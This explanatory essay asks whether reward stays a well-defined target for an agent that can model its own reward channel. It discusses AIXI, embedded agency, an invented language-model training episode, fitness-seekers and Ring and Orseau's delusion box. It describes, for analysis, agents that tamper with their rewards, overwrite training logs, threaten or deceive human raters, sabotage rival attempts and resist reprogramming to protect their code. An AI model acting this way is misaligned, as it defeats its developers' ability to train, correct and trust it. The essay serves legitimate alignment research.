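# Whether reward remains a stable target for an agent that models its own reward channel

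## Reward, embedded agents and changes of world model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from numbers, called rewards, that score its behaviour. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Textbooks describe the agent's goal as getting as much reward as possible over time, which treats reward as one clear quantity. This is roughly right for a chess program that gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is less clear for an agent capable enough to find out where its rewards come from. Such an agent may learn that a reward is a number in a register (a small storage cell in a computer), that a person's rating or another program's output put the number there, and that its own actions can affect the register, the person and the program. Theorists of artificial agents have not settled whether "reward" still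 refers to something definite for such an agent, or whether the agent would keep pursuing it.

### The loop and its boundary

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the standard account of the loop between agent and environment. At each discrete time step, the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single real number, and a new state. If part of the state is hidden, the agent gets only an observation, such as a camera image, and has to infer the rest. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

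One of the chapter's examples is an office robot that collects empty soda cans. It gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, so a good policy has to balance searching against recharging.

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They grant that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies. They still treat this computation as external, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to alter at will. The agent may know everything about how its reward is produced, but it does not have absolute control over it. The textbook therefore adopts the fixity of reward as a modelling convention rather than deriving it from the way robots are built.

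The same chapter states Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a *received* scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright.

### Reward and utility

A utility function assigns a value to ways the world could be, and the agent picks actions that make the valuable ones likely. Unlike with reward, the agent doesn't need to receive a signal. If the can robot has a utility function that counts the cans in its bin, it uses its world model to estimate how many cans a plan would put there. A can that drops into the bin unnoticed counts as much as any other, whereas a robot that runs on reward gets nothing for that can unless some device registers it.

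Anja Heinisch's 2012 post *Universal agents and utility functions* contrasts rewards with utility functions. In its example, a human called Bob rewards an agent by pushing a button. A sufficiently smart agent will work out that it can threaten Bob, deceive him or have someone else take his place, none of which requires furthering Bob's goals. If Bob is replaced with a box that computes the reward and displays it as bars on a screen, the agent tries to get the bars as high as possible, and nothing ties them to any pattern in the environment. A utility function would tie the agent's goal to such a pattern, but somebody would have to specify in advance how to recognise it, which Heinisch calls a strictly harder problem than handing out rewards. Formally, reward is a special case of utility in which the utility function adds up the reward entries in the agent's history.

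A third kind of goal lies between these two and is easy to mistake for a goal about the world. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) let an agent assign utility to any interaction history, which is the full record of its actions and percepts. A percept is an observation together with the reward, if there is one. The agent's utility need not depend on reward specifically. But the history records only what passed in and out of the agent, so two worlds that produce the same history get the same utility, even if they differ elsewhere. A utility function over states of the world can assign them different utilities.

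### AIXI

The purest case of reward as an input is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI takes every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler environments more weight, drops those that its experience contradicts, and chooses the action with the highest expected total of future reward under the weighted hypotheses that remain. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line:

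$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \bigl[r_k + \cdots + r_m\bigr] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that prints a sequence of observations *o* and rewards *r* when a universal computer *U* runs it on the agent's actions *a*. The last sum covers the programs that print one particular sequence and weights each by two to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer counts about a thousand times less. The square bracket contains the rewards the agent tries to maximize, from the present step *k* to its last step *m*. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send and select the best action at each of these steps. The agent needs no separate learning rule, because a program whose output doesn't match the history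 so far drops out of the last sum.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as, by definition, the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. It adds that neither AIXI nor the measure is computable, so nobody can run AIXI. Theorists use it as a standard for comparing other agents, and two of its features matter for the question of reward.

The first is that the square bracket contains only reward symbols. Suppose one program simulates an office with cans in it and another simulates only the voltage on a wire. If both print the same observations and rewards whatever the agent does, which one is true makes no difference to AIXI's choice of actions. The difference can matter only if the programs predict different rewards for some course of action. Hutter's first paper on the model, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, defines the system's utility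 as the sum of its future credits, so "utility" in this part of the literature can mean the summed reward that other authors contrast with utility.

The other feature is that AIXI is outside the environments it models. Each program *q* takes actions as input and outputs percepts, and the maximisation happens outside *q*. No event inside *q* can therefore overwrite the rule that picks the actions, or tamper with a reward between *q*'s output and the agent.

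### Agents inside their environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to a man playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and never has to consider whether something in the game will alter his brain. They call such agents dualistic. Robots and computer programs are instead embedded in their environments, so events there can change their sensors, memory and code. Demski and Garrabrant write that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about itself and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of everything else. They add that these four features are connected. For example, a large enough environment might contain copies of the agent, making it unclear which inputs belong to it.

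How much of the AIXI framework still applies depends on how fully the agent is embedded in its environment. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, embed the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but an outside device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each time step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the actual one, which may differ. In the second stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. The final equations have no separate symbols for action, observation and reward, only a utility function that scores the successive states of a region of the world that starts out as the agent's code. In one example, the world is a grid of cells, and utility is 1 while a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives and 0 afterwards. Orseau and Ring also note that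 the agent need not represent this utility function anywhere inside itself.

AIXI is defined as receiving reward through a separate channel. The fully embedded model has no such channel, so a theorist who wants one has to designate some part of the world as the reward channel.

Theorists have not agreed on an embedded successor to AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) doubt that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. They think more highly of reflective AIXI, which can reason about environments containing agents as powerful as itself but still has unlimited computing power. They also analyse the most direct fix, an agent that predicts its own actions and its percepts by the same rules, and prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that only echoes each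 action back. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, so it does not settle how the agent would perform when choosing its own. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats that agent as an example of what goes wrong with embedding, not as a candidate solution. Without an agreed successor, much of the formal work on reward embeds only the agent's sensors, memory or code and leaves the rest of the agent outside the environment.

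### When a goal's terms disappear

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states that its world model uses to describe the world. As the agent learns, it may discover that this ontology is wrong, and not just the details of its model. If its designers defined its goal in terms of those objects and states, and the agent then adopts a better model without them, the goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

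De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The goal is easy to define in this model because temperature depends on the movement of atoms, which the model contains. Then the agent switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined. The new model may not include them at all. The agent may now predict thermometer readings better than before but have no way to tell which states of the new model satisfy its goal. It needs a translation from the new terms to the old, and de Blanc sketches a procedure for finding one.

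De Blanc also notes that an agent can avoid the crisis if its goal is defined over percepts, as AIXI's is. He argues that the set of percept sequences the agent could receive stays the same, whatever else it revises. He still finds this solution unsatisfactory, because the people who build an agent care about changes in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, produced by an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. This objection concerns what designers want, and it doesn't refute the claim that an agent actually pursuing reward can keep its goal when its model of physics improves.

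That claim is open to doubt because receiving a reward is itself a physical event, even though the number 1 is the same whether the world consists of atoms, fields or something nobody has thought of yet. Suppose that the can robot has a scale under its bin. When a can lands, the scale closes a circuit, and a chip writes a 1 into a register that the learning program reads. This is a small example of a reward channel, the physical and computational chain that runs from a judged event to the number that trains or informs the agent. A robot with a good enough world model will represent this chain too, and will find that events in it which have always occurred together can be separated. For instance, the robot could rest its arm on the scale and produce a 1 without a can landing. AIXI doesn't have to work out which of these events is the reward, because its reward is whatever comes in. For a robot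 that is part of the office, "what comes in" describes events in the office, and the robot can revise that description as its model of the office improves. De Blanc himself leaves for later work the question of what an agent should do when somebody replaces its sensors.

In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain and a reward that combines its own "well-being" with a teacher's approval. He asks whether the robot would hack its reward system, as a person takes drugs, and answers that it likely would not, since its long-term reward would be small if the habit killed it. He then refers the reader to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau on the delusion box, a hypothetical device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. He also describes the robot threatening its teacher to get more reward.

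### Three senses of "stable"

Whether reward stays stable for an agent that models its own reward channel is several questions in one. This section coins three terms to separate them, since none of the works above does so in quite this way. Reward is *defined* if it has a value in every world model the agent may adopt, *determinate* if it picks out one thing, and *retained* if the agent keeps pursuing it once the agent can change it.

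De Blanc's temperature goal, treated as if it were a reward, is well defined in the classical model, where it refers to the motion of certain atoms, but becomes undefined when the agent adopts a model without atoms. The can robot's reward instead has several possible definitions, because cans, scale readings and the contents of a register all have values in any model good enough to describe an office. The robot's past experience can't settle which of them "reward" meant, because they always changed together.

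Whether an agent keeps its goal is a separate question from whether the goal is ambiguous. Suppose the designers remove the ambiguity by writing a goal that refers only to the register's contents. An agent able to edit its own code might still either keep that goal or replace it. An agent might also keep an ambiguous goal. Two copies of the can robot could both keep "reward" as their goal, yet one could start leaning on the scale while the other goes on picking up cans.

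Whether an agent has kept its goal often depends on what we take its reward to be. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes a Bayesian agent, closely related to AIXI, in a small simulated maze with a reward dispenser and a tile that would alter the agent's percepts so that every one carried the maximum reward. At first the agent searched for the dispenser. Once the tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, it went straight there instead. Every action then brought the same reward, so the agent had no incentive to do anything useful. The agent kept its goal throughout if its reward was the number in the percept, but dropped that goal when it turned towards the tile if its reward was what the dispenser gives out.

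## What "reward" can refer to along the channel

In Aslanides's maze, "reward" could refer to two things. It could refer to many more in the training of a large language model, a neural network that writes text, because several programs, and sometimes a person, come between the model's answer and the change to the network. The easiest way to find them is to follow one invented training episode from the answer to its effects.

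### One training episode

Suppose a company is training a model to write code, and the model has to write a function that sorts invoices by date. Its function compares months and days but ignores years, so it fails on any list that runs past New Year. That failure is the task outcome, a fact about how the program behaves. No computer stores it as a number until someone or something checks the program.

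The check might be a person who reads the code and clicks a rating, which goes into a database. Or it might be a test script that runs the function on sample lists and prints how many came out right. In this episode the script has four lists, and two run past New Year, so the function scores 0.5.

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second neural network that learns from past ratings to predict how a person would rate a new answer. Its output is a single number in the memory of a graphics chip. The company's reward model scores code without running it, and it gives the tidy, well-commented invoice function a 0.9.

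*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls whatever actually computes the reward, typically a program on a nearby computer, the implemented reward function. The intended reward function is the one that would encourage the task the designers had in mind. In the invented episode, the company trains on the reward model and runs the test script only for monitoring. Real projects sometimes work this way. *Logs of PURE*, a record of training runs on a mathematics model, tracks whether each answer is correct and, separately, whether the reward agrees with its correctness. In the runs that used only rewards from a model that grades the steps of a solution, the correctness figure was not used in training.

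The training program next turns the reward model's output into a score. Here it subtracts 0.1 because the answer is long, and it keeps the resulting 0.8 in working memory. It also writes a copy to a log for the developers. Thinking Machines' *RL Training Outputs*, the documentation for the company's training software, lists a file with an entry for every attempt and its rewards, and users can keep such logs on a local disk or in cloud storage. PyTorch's *LogScalar*, a component of a machine-learning library, copies the reward in one direction, from the training batch to the log, under a name such as "r_training". In *Log per-step intrinsic curiosity reward (ICM) during training*, a forum post about another training program, a code comment describes the variable that holds the collected rewards as "used for reporting only". Now suppose that the invoice model also left a small program running,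 which waits for the log entry and changes the 0.8 there to 1.

The training program usually compares the score with a baseline before using it to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Say the model tries every problem eight times and its attempts at this one average 0.6. This attempt scored 0.8, so it has an advantage of 0.2. A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, so the same score would have made this answer less likely if the average had been 0.85. Finally, the company copies the trained weights to the servers its customers use, and the model there writes slightly more functions that ignore the year.

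The table lists the links in this episode. All its values are invented.

| Link | What carries it | Value in the invented episode |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | The function's behaviour when it runs | Wrong |
| Human rating | An entry in a database | None for this answer; older ratings trained the reward model |
| Test script | The printed output of a program | 0.5, for monitoring only |
| Reward model | The output of a second neural network | 0.9 |
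| Score used in training | A number in the training program's memory | 0.8 |
| Logged reward | An entry in a file | 1, after the overwriting |
| Advantage | Another number in the training program's memory | 0.2 |
| Weight update | Small changes to the model's weights | Similar answers become more likely |
| Influence in deployment | Copies of the weights on the customers' servers | More functions that ignore the year |

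### Changing one link and not the others

The test script and the log are side branches of the channel here, so changing a number in either one doesn't change the weight update.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, 2026), an essay on the goals that training might give an AI, describes a model that wants a high value for the reward "as used for SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights). If the model found a bug that let it overwrite that number, it would do so even if the tests failed and the logged reward stayed low. The invoice episode is the reverse case, in which the log shows 1 but training still uses 0.8. Overwriting the log fully succeeds for a model that wants a high number there, but gains nothing for one that wants a high number in the training program's memory.

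The log could still matter later if the developers use it to decide which version of the model to release. A false entry might then affect what the deployed model is like without changing any weights. A model that wanted to be deployed would therefore have a reason to falsify the log, unless it expected the developers to notice.

A model can also interfere earlier in the channel. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates two cases that people often call by the same name. In specification gaming, the agent arranges the world so that its reward function gives a high value in a way its creators did not intend, as the model would if it filled the invoice function with reassuring comments. In reward function input tampering, the agent gives the reward function the input it would receive if something desirable had happened. The model would do this if it submitted the faulty function but gave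 the reward model someone else's correct one to read. Either would raise the reward model's output, the score and the advantage together, so none of these numbers would show that anything was wrong.

### Who receives the reward

AIXI gets its reward as an input, as part of every percept. Everitt and colleagues likewise define the observed reward as the output of the reward process and the input to the agent. A language model normally has no such input. Many developers train language models with policy-gradient methods, which in their basic form change the weights *θ* after an episode by this rule:

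$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_t (G_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here *h* is the text the model reads at step *t*, *a* is what it writes next, and *π* is the probability it gave to writing that. The gradient, ∇, is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely. *G* is the return, *b* is the baseline, and *α* is a small number that scales the step. The rewards enter only through *G*, which helps determine how far the weights move and whether *a* becomes more or less likely. The model reads only *h*, which doesn't include the rewards. In the invoice example, the reward model produced its 0.9 after the model had stopped writing. The update then made similar answers a little more likely, but it left no record of the 0.9 in the network.

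A model in this position can pursue reward only by guessing what earns it, from the wording of the task or from what it has learned about how companies train models. One exception is a coding model that can run the test script and see the result. Another is an experimental condition in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), where the model's own grades for its work control its reward. The model then produces part of the channel, and it can earn more either by doing the task better or by reporting a better grade.

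Whether a language model receives its reward therefore depends on what we count as the agent. The network and the program that trains it together receive a reward in every episode, but the network alone usually doesn't. Sutton and Barto's convention places anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily outside the agent, but it leaves this choice open because they allow the boundary to vary with the purpose. In a complicated robot, for instance, one agent's high-level decisions may be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In practice, they write, choosing the task's states, actions and rewards determines the boundary.

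Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn has mathematical consequences even without tampering. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that pre-processing the agent's data can count as part of the agent or part of the environment. Value functions, which give the expected return from each state, depend on this choice, so they are not uniquely defined. Jiang is concerned with guarantees for learning algorithms and offers an analysis that doesn't depend on the boundary.

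That remedy doesn't obviously help if the agent's abilities move the boundary. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the usual distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. Consider a model that learns to write any score it likes into the training program's memory. Sutton and Barto's rule now puts that number on the agent's side of the boundary, yet they also count the computation of reward as external to the agent. We could say the reward was always the reward model's output, or that it was always the task outcome. The rule works well for setting up a learning problem, but it can't settle which of these "reward" refers to once the agent controls part of the channel.

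### Episode, action or deployment

Suppose we do settle on the number that training uses. It is still unclear over what stretch of behaviour a model would want this number to be high, or whether it would want the number at all and not the influence that comes with it. Mallen uses the term fitness-seekers for AIs that want to influence how the deployed model behaves, or want something that closely precedes this influence in the chain of causes. Three kinds are central to the essay, which leaves open whether training will produce any of them:

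- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for the current action and has no direct interest in how the episode's other actions fare.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to be the AI that does the work in deployment, even if it has to give up reward to get there.

An episode here is a set of actions that share a reward. An episode need not be a single conversation or transcript. If developers train a model to write code and then reward it separately for admitting its mistakes, the coding and the admission are different episodes. Several transcripts can belong to the same episode if one reward depends on the work in all of them.

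The term "reward on the episode" fits the usual practice in training language models, where a single reward comes at the end. If later rewards count in full, every action in the episode then has a return equal to that reward. Seekers of either quantity would behave identically, so good training results couldn't reveal which one a model had learned to want. When rewards come at several steps, as Mallen notes, reward on the episode is ill-defined, while each action still has a return:

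$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose an agent takes three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and the discount *γ* is 0.5. The first action's return is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, the second's is 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the third's is 2. "The reward on the episode" might mean the sum of the rewards (3), the discounted sum from the start (1.5) or the last reward (2).

The difference can change what a model does. Suppose its first action could instead lead to rewards of 0, 0 and 4. The total would rise from 3 to 4, but the first action's return would fall from 1.5 to 1. A model whose goal was the highest total would take this option, and one whose goal was a high return on its current action would refuse it. But different returns don't by themselves create conflicts between the actions in an episode. With ordinary discounting, choosing later actions to maximize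 their own returns also serves the returns of earlier actions. Conflicts can arise when developers add a separate approval score to each action, or when the training program clips advantages, limiting how much any one action can change the model.

Clipping can also separate return from influence. Mallen says it usually limits how much one training step can change an action's probability to around 20%. Beyond that point a higher return no longer brings a larger update, so a model that took risks for extremely high returns would have less influence on its successors than one that aimed at influence directly. Mallen thinks the model could just as plausibly keep wanting return but stop caring about very high values. Another candidate is reward relative to other attempts at the same problem, which some training methods use to score each attempt, as in the invoice episode. A model trained this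 way might want a high relative reward, and could get it by sabotaging the other attempts.

Developers might tell some of these goals apart with what Mallen calls an honest test. They truthfully offer the model full control over its weights and training in an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should take the offer, even if the developers are likely to discard it afterwards. A deployment influence seeker should decline, because it wants to be deployed. The test depends on the model believing the offer. It might well suspect that the developers will step in and train it to behave differently, so a refusal is weaker evidence than an acceptance. Mallen also expects real models to have mixed motives.

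### Which part of the process a model might value

Mallen takes the phrase "reward on the episode" from Joe Carlsmith, who defined the goal more broadly in 2023. For Carlsmith, a reward-on-the-episode seeker understands how its developers are training it and intrinsically values doing well by some component of the reward process for the episode. That component might be the data the process collects about the AI's behaviour, the evaluation of those data, or the stored number used to update the weights. An AI doesn't count if it seeks reward only as a means to something else, such as later power, or if it simply wants to write correct functions, although Carlsmith admits that the distinction between the process and what it rewards isn't always clear.

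His idea of an episode also differs slightly from Mallen's. He means the period within which training pushes a model to care about consequences, so training does not penalize a model for ignoring everything after it. This period may differ from what developers call an episode, and finding its length requires looking at how the updates work.

Carlsmith treats the components together because they are likely to be tightly correlated during training. He adds that models valuing different components might behave very differently outside training. One might try to manipulate sensor readings, another the judgements of people or reward models, and another the numbers in some database. In the invoice episode, some of these models would falsify the log and others would not.

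Carlsmith also suggests, more hesitantly, that models could differ in ways that a list of physical links doesn't capture. One model might want the reward it will actually get, and another the reward it would get if the developers selected the episode for evaluation. Only the first would have a reason to get the episode selected. A third might want a good score from a hypothetical panel of judges who never see its work. It would have no physical evaluation to tamper with, and Carlsmith is less sure what it would do.

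A similar distinction concerns time. A model trained in 2023 might aim for whatever the 2023 reward process would have scored highly, or for a high score from whichever process is in use. The first model has less reason to interfere with the current process, since changing it wouldn't change how the old one would have scored its behavior. But Carlsmith thinks the first goal is less likely. If training continued in 2024 with a different process, a model still aiming at the old one would score worse wherever the two scored behavior differently, and the updates would push it away from that goal.

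## The delusion box: reward as an input the agent can rewrite

"Reward" could refer to several links in the channel, and AIXI's definition picks the last one, the number that the agent receives. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what an agent like AIXI would do if it could also set that number itself. The paper compares this agent with three others that pursue something other than reward, then considers what changes if the agent can lose its own code. It presents its results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems, although it gives proofs where possible.

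### How the box works

Ring and Orseau divide the world that the agent interacts with into an inner environment and a delusion box. For the can robot, the inner environment would be the office. At each step *t* it produces an observation, which includes a reward, and the box applies a function *d* to this observation before passing it on:

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here *oᵉ* is the observation that leaves the inner environment, and *o* is the observation that reaches the agent. The agent chooses the function through its actions, each of which has two parts: a program for the box and an ordinary action, such as moving an arm, for the inner environment. The box initially passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the box's program, so nothing in the office can react to it.

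Suppose the robot programs the box to change the reward to 1 and leave every other input unchanged. If no can has landed in the bin, the reward leaves the office as 0 but reaches the robot as 1, along with an accurate camera image of the empty bin. In practice, the "box" could be any means by which an agent changes its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues its rewards.

The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has already explored enough to be as confident as necessary that a box exists. (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne later examined how experience might lead an agent to such a belief.)

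All the agents in the comparison choose actions by a generalised version of AIXI's rule:

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here *h* is the history so far, *u* is the utility of its latest step, *w* weights that step by how far ahead it lies, and *ρ* is the agent's probability for each possible next observation. The value of a history is the weighted utility of its latest step plus the expected value of continuing with the best action. The agents differ in their weights and, more importantly, in their utility functions.

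| Agent | Utility of a step | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the observations so far achieve the goal at this step, otherwise 0 | Shows itself observations that achieve the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Feeds itself a sequence it can predict |
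| Knowledge-seeking | Higher the more hypotheses its history has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

### When the reward agent uses the box

Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward per step it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output 1 brings a reward of 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so it is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving the box alone brings *r̄* if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*). The agent must use the box once the first quantity exceeds the second:

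$$P > P\bar r + (1-P) \;\iff\; P(2-\bar r) > 1 \;\iff\; P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

The more reward ordinary work brings, the surer the agent has to be that there is a box before the argument applies. An agent that would otherwise earn nothing (*r̄* = 0) uses the box once *P* is above 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.67 for *r̄* = 0.5 and about 0.91 for *r̄* = 0.9. With *r̄* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.95, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.95 and ignoring it at most 0.905.

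The agent switches at these thresholds at the latest, and it may well switch earlier. The derivation favors ordinary work, because it assumes that every world without a box gives the maximum reward for ordinary work and none for a failed attempt to program a box. If a failed attempt lost the agent no reward, any *P* above zero would be enough to make it switch, provided its *r̄* was below 1. Ring and Orseau also note that a Gödel machine, which rewrites its own program when it can prove that the change raises its expected utility, offers no protection, because using the box does raise expected utility.

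The word "delusion" does not fit this agent well, because the agent has no false beliefs about the cans or the box and can leave all its inputs except the reward unaltered. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour with human drug use but point out that the agent, unlike a person on drugs, keeps its ability to reason and receive information from the world.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

It might seem that the trouble comes from reward, and that an agent with a goal of its own would ignore the box. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent uses it too, because its utility function decides whether the goal has been reached by looking only at the agent's observations. Suppose the can robot's goal is for its camera to show a full bin. The agent can reach its goal at most once, and the value of doing so halves with each step of delay. If the shortest run of observations that satisfies the goal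 has length *n*, and ordinary work would take *l* actions, then the agent uses the box no later than when

$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If ordinary work takes twelve actions and the box can show the right pictures in two, the threshold is 2^−10, or about one in a thousand. So the goal agent needs far less confidence in the box than the reward agent does, at least when its task is slow. Bill Hibbard later replied that an agent can avoid the box if its utility function scores the environment it infers from its observations rather than the observations themselves.

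The prediction-seeking agent can make fewer errors by using the delusion box than by learning about the office. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining hypotheses, by weight, so an agent that gave the true hypothesis a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ makes roughly 100 errors before it has learned everything. The hypothesis that some delusion box exists is less specific and so has more weight. If that weight were 2⁻¹⁰, the agent would learn about the box after about ten errors, long before it understood the office. It could then set the box to output something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros. It would avoid the remaining 90 or so errors, but it would no longer observe the office.

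The same figures show why the knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. Its utility rises as the total weight of the hypotheses consistent with its history falls, so it seeks observations that rule out hypotheses. Observations it wrote itself would look the same in every world with a box, so they can reduce the remaining weight only to 2 to the power of −10, the combined weight of all those worlds. To get closer to 2 to the power of −100, the agent has to observe the inner environment's actual output, which it can't do while the box is overwriting that output.

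This argument applies to an optimal version of the agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment while its utility still depends on what a learner would have ruled out. Ring and Orseau expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They claim only that the optimal agent will not use the box consistently, so it may still use it occasionally.

They conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in the environment, "only in some inner value", and that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The first conclusion follows from how they define utility. The second needs more support, because an agent that seeks knowledge is of little use to somebody who wants cans collected, and knowledge-seeking agents also have weaknesses.

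### Two demonstrations in a maze

Aslanides simulated several kinds of knowledge-seeking agent. Two of them, like Ring and Orseau's, seek high-entropy inputs, which are hard to predict. When Aslanides put a tile that emitted random percepts next to their starting position, both agents stopped exploring and stayed there watching the noise. A third agent valued an observation by how much it expected to learn from it, and it ignored the noise because it learned nothing from random percepts. So an agent can avoid writing its own inputs and still get stuck on inputs that carry no useful information.

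The tile that drew Aslanides's agent away from the reward dispenser in the maze described earlier works much like a delusion box with a single program. It replaces the reward in every later percept with the largest integer that the simulation's programming language can safely represent, roughly 10^16. In the thesis's standard mazes, the dispenser gives a reward of 100 and each move between tiles carries a penalty of 1.

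The maze illustrates Ring and Orseau's argument more than it tests it. Aslanides designed it to show the behaviour and calls that behaviour rational "almost by definition" for an agent that maximizes reward. The choice is also much easier than in Ring and Orseau's model, where no reward can exceed 1. The tile's reward is 10^16, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance that it worked would have an expected reward of 10,000, far more than the dispenser could give in the six steps that the agent could plan ahead. The demonstration does show that an agent doesn't need unlimited computing power to behave this way, since a short-sighted planner does the same once the opportunity is close enough.

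### When the agent can lose its code

Until now, nothing in the environment could harm the agent, so using the box carried no risk. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. As in the partly embedded model described earlier, an outside device runs the code, and the agent can only propose the code's next version.

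They then introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step if its original code is still in place and 0 otherwise. Their main result is that an optimal reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an optimal survival agent in a special case that meets these conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run, the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action.
- The simpleton makes the box output 0, so reward is zero for as long as it runs.
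- The reward-seeker can use the box without losing any information. It receives the altered reward, and the rest of its observation can still contain the true one.

While the original code is running, an optimal agent keeps the box set to 1 and gets the maximum reward at every step. If something replaces that code with the simpleton, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in place, and so is the survival agent's utility. If the code lasts for seven of the next ten steps, both agents score 7. They also look equally far ahead, so the same plans are best for both.

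For the can robot, this would mean that cans matter only as far as they affect its code. It would keep collecting cans if the office staff would otherwise reprogram it, but it would have no reason to continue if it could stop them from reprogramming it.

The equivalence depends on the special conditions. If the replacement program also set the box to 1, losing the original code would not reduce the agent's reward. A reward-seeker would then have no reason to protect the code, but a survival agent still would. Ring and Orseau nevertheless say that the result has a more general meaning, and that real reinforcement learning agents with access to a delusion box could behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would come to act like the optimal one. However, they establish the result only for two programs and an agent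 that already knows its environment.

A learning survival agent can also be too cautious. In one of their examples, an action deletes the agent's program for one step, after which the environment restores it. Once the agent is confident enough that the action has this effect, it never takes the action again, so it would never find out if the danger later disappeared.

The other agents behave differently when they can lose their code. The goal and prediction agents have to replace real observations to use the box, so they can't watch for threats while using it. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first find a safe state, perhaps by hiding, removing the threats or negotiating, before using the box. Alternatively, it might just pursue its goal in the inner environment. The knowledge-seeker also tries to protect its code, but it doesn't aim only to survive, because it gains nothing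 from staying intact unless it learns something new.

### Why the reward stays fixed

Reward is stable in Ring and Orseau's model in each of the senses distinguished earlier, even when the agent tampers with it. It is defined because every hypothesis the agent considers is a program that outputs observations, and every observation includes a reward. It is determinate because the utility function depends only on the reward that leaves the box, not on the reward that leaves the inner environment. The agent also keeps its goal, since it uses the box to get more of what it was already pursuing.

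All of this depends on Ring and Orseau's choice to define the agent's observation as whatever leaves the box. The agent can program the box, but it can't change that definition. If they added a second box after the first, the second box's output would become the observation, and the agent would want that output to be 1.

The physics of a real can robot doesn't mark any one link of the reward channel as the point where the number reaches the agent, so a modeller has to choose one. Two modellers who chose different links would predict different tampering by the same robot, although each would describe its reward as well defined. The delusion box gives good grounds for expecting an agent that maximizes its input to take control of that input, but it doesn't define the input of an agent that is itself part of the office.

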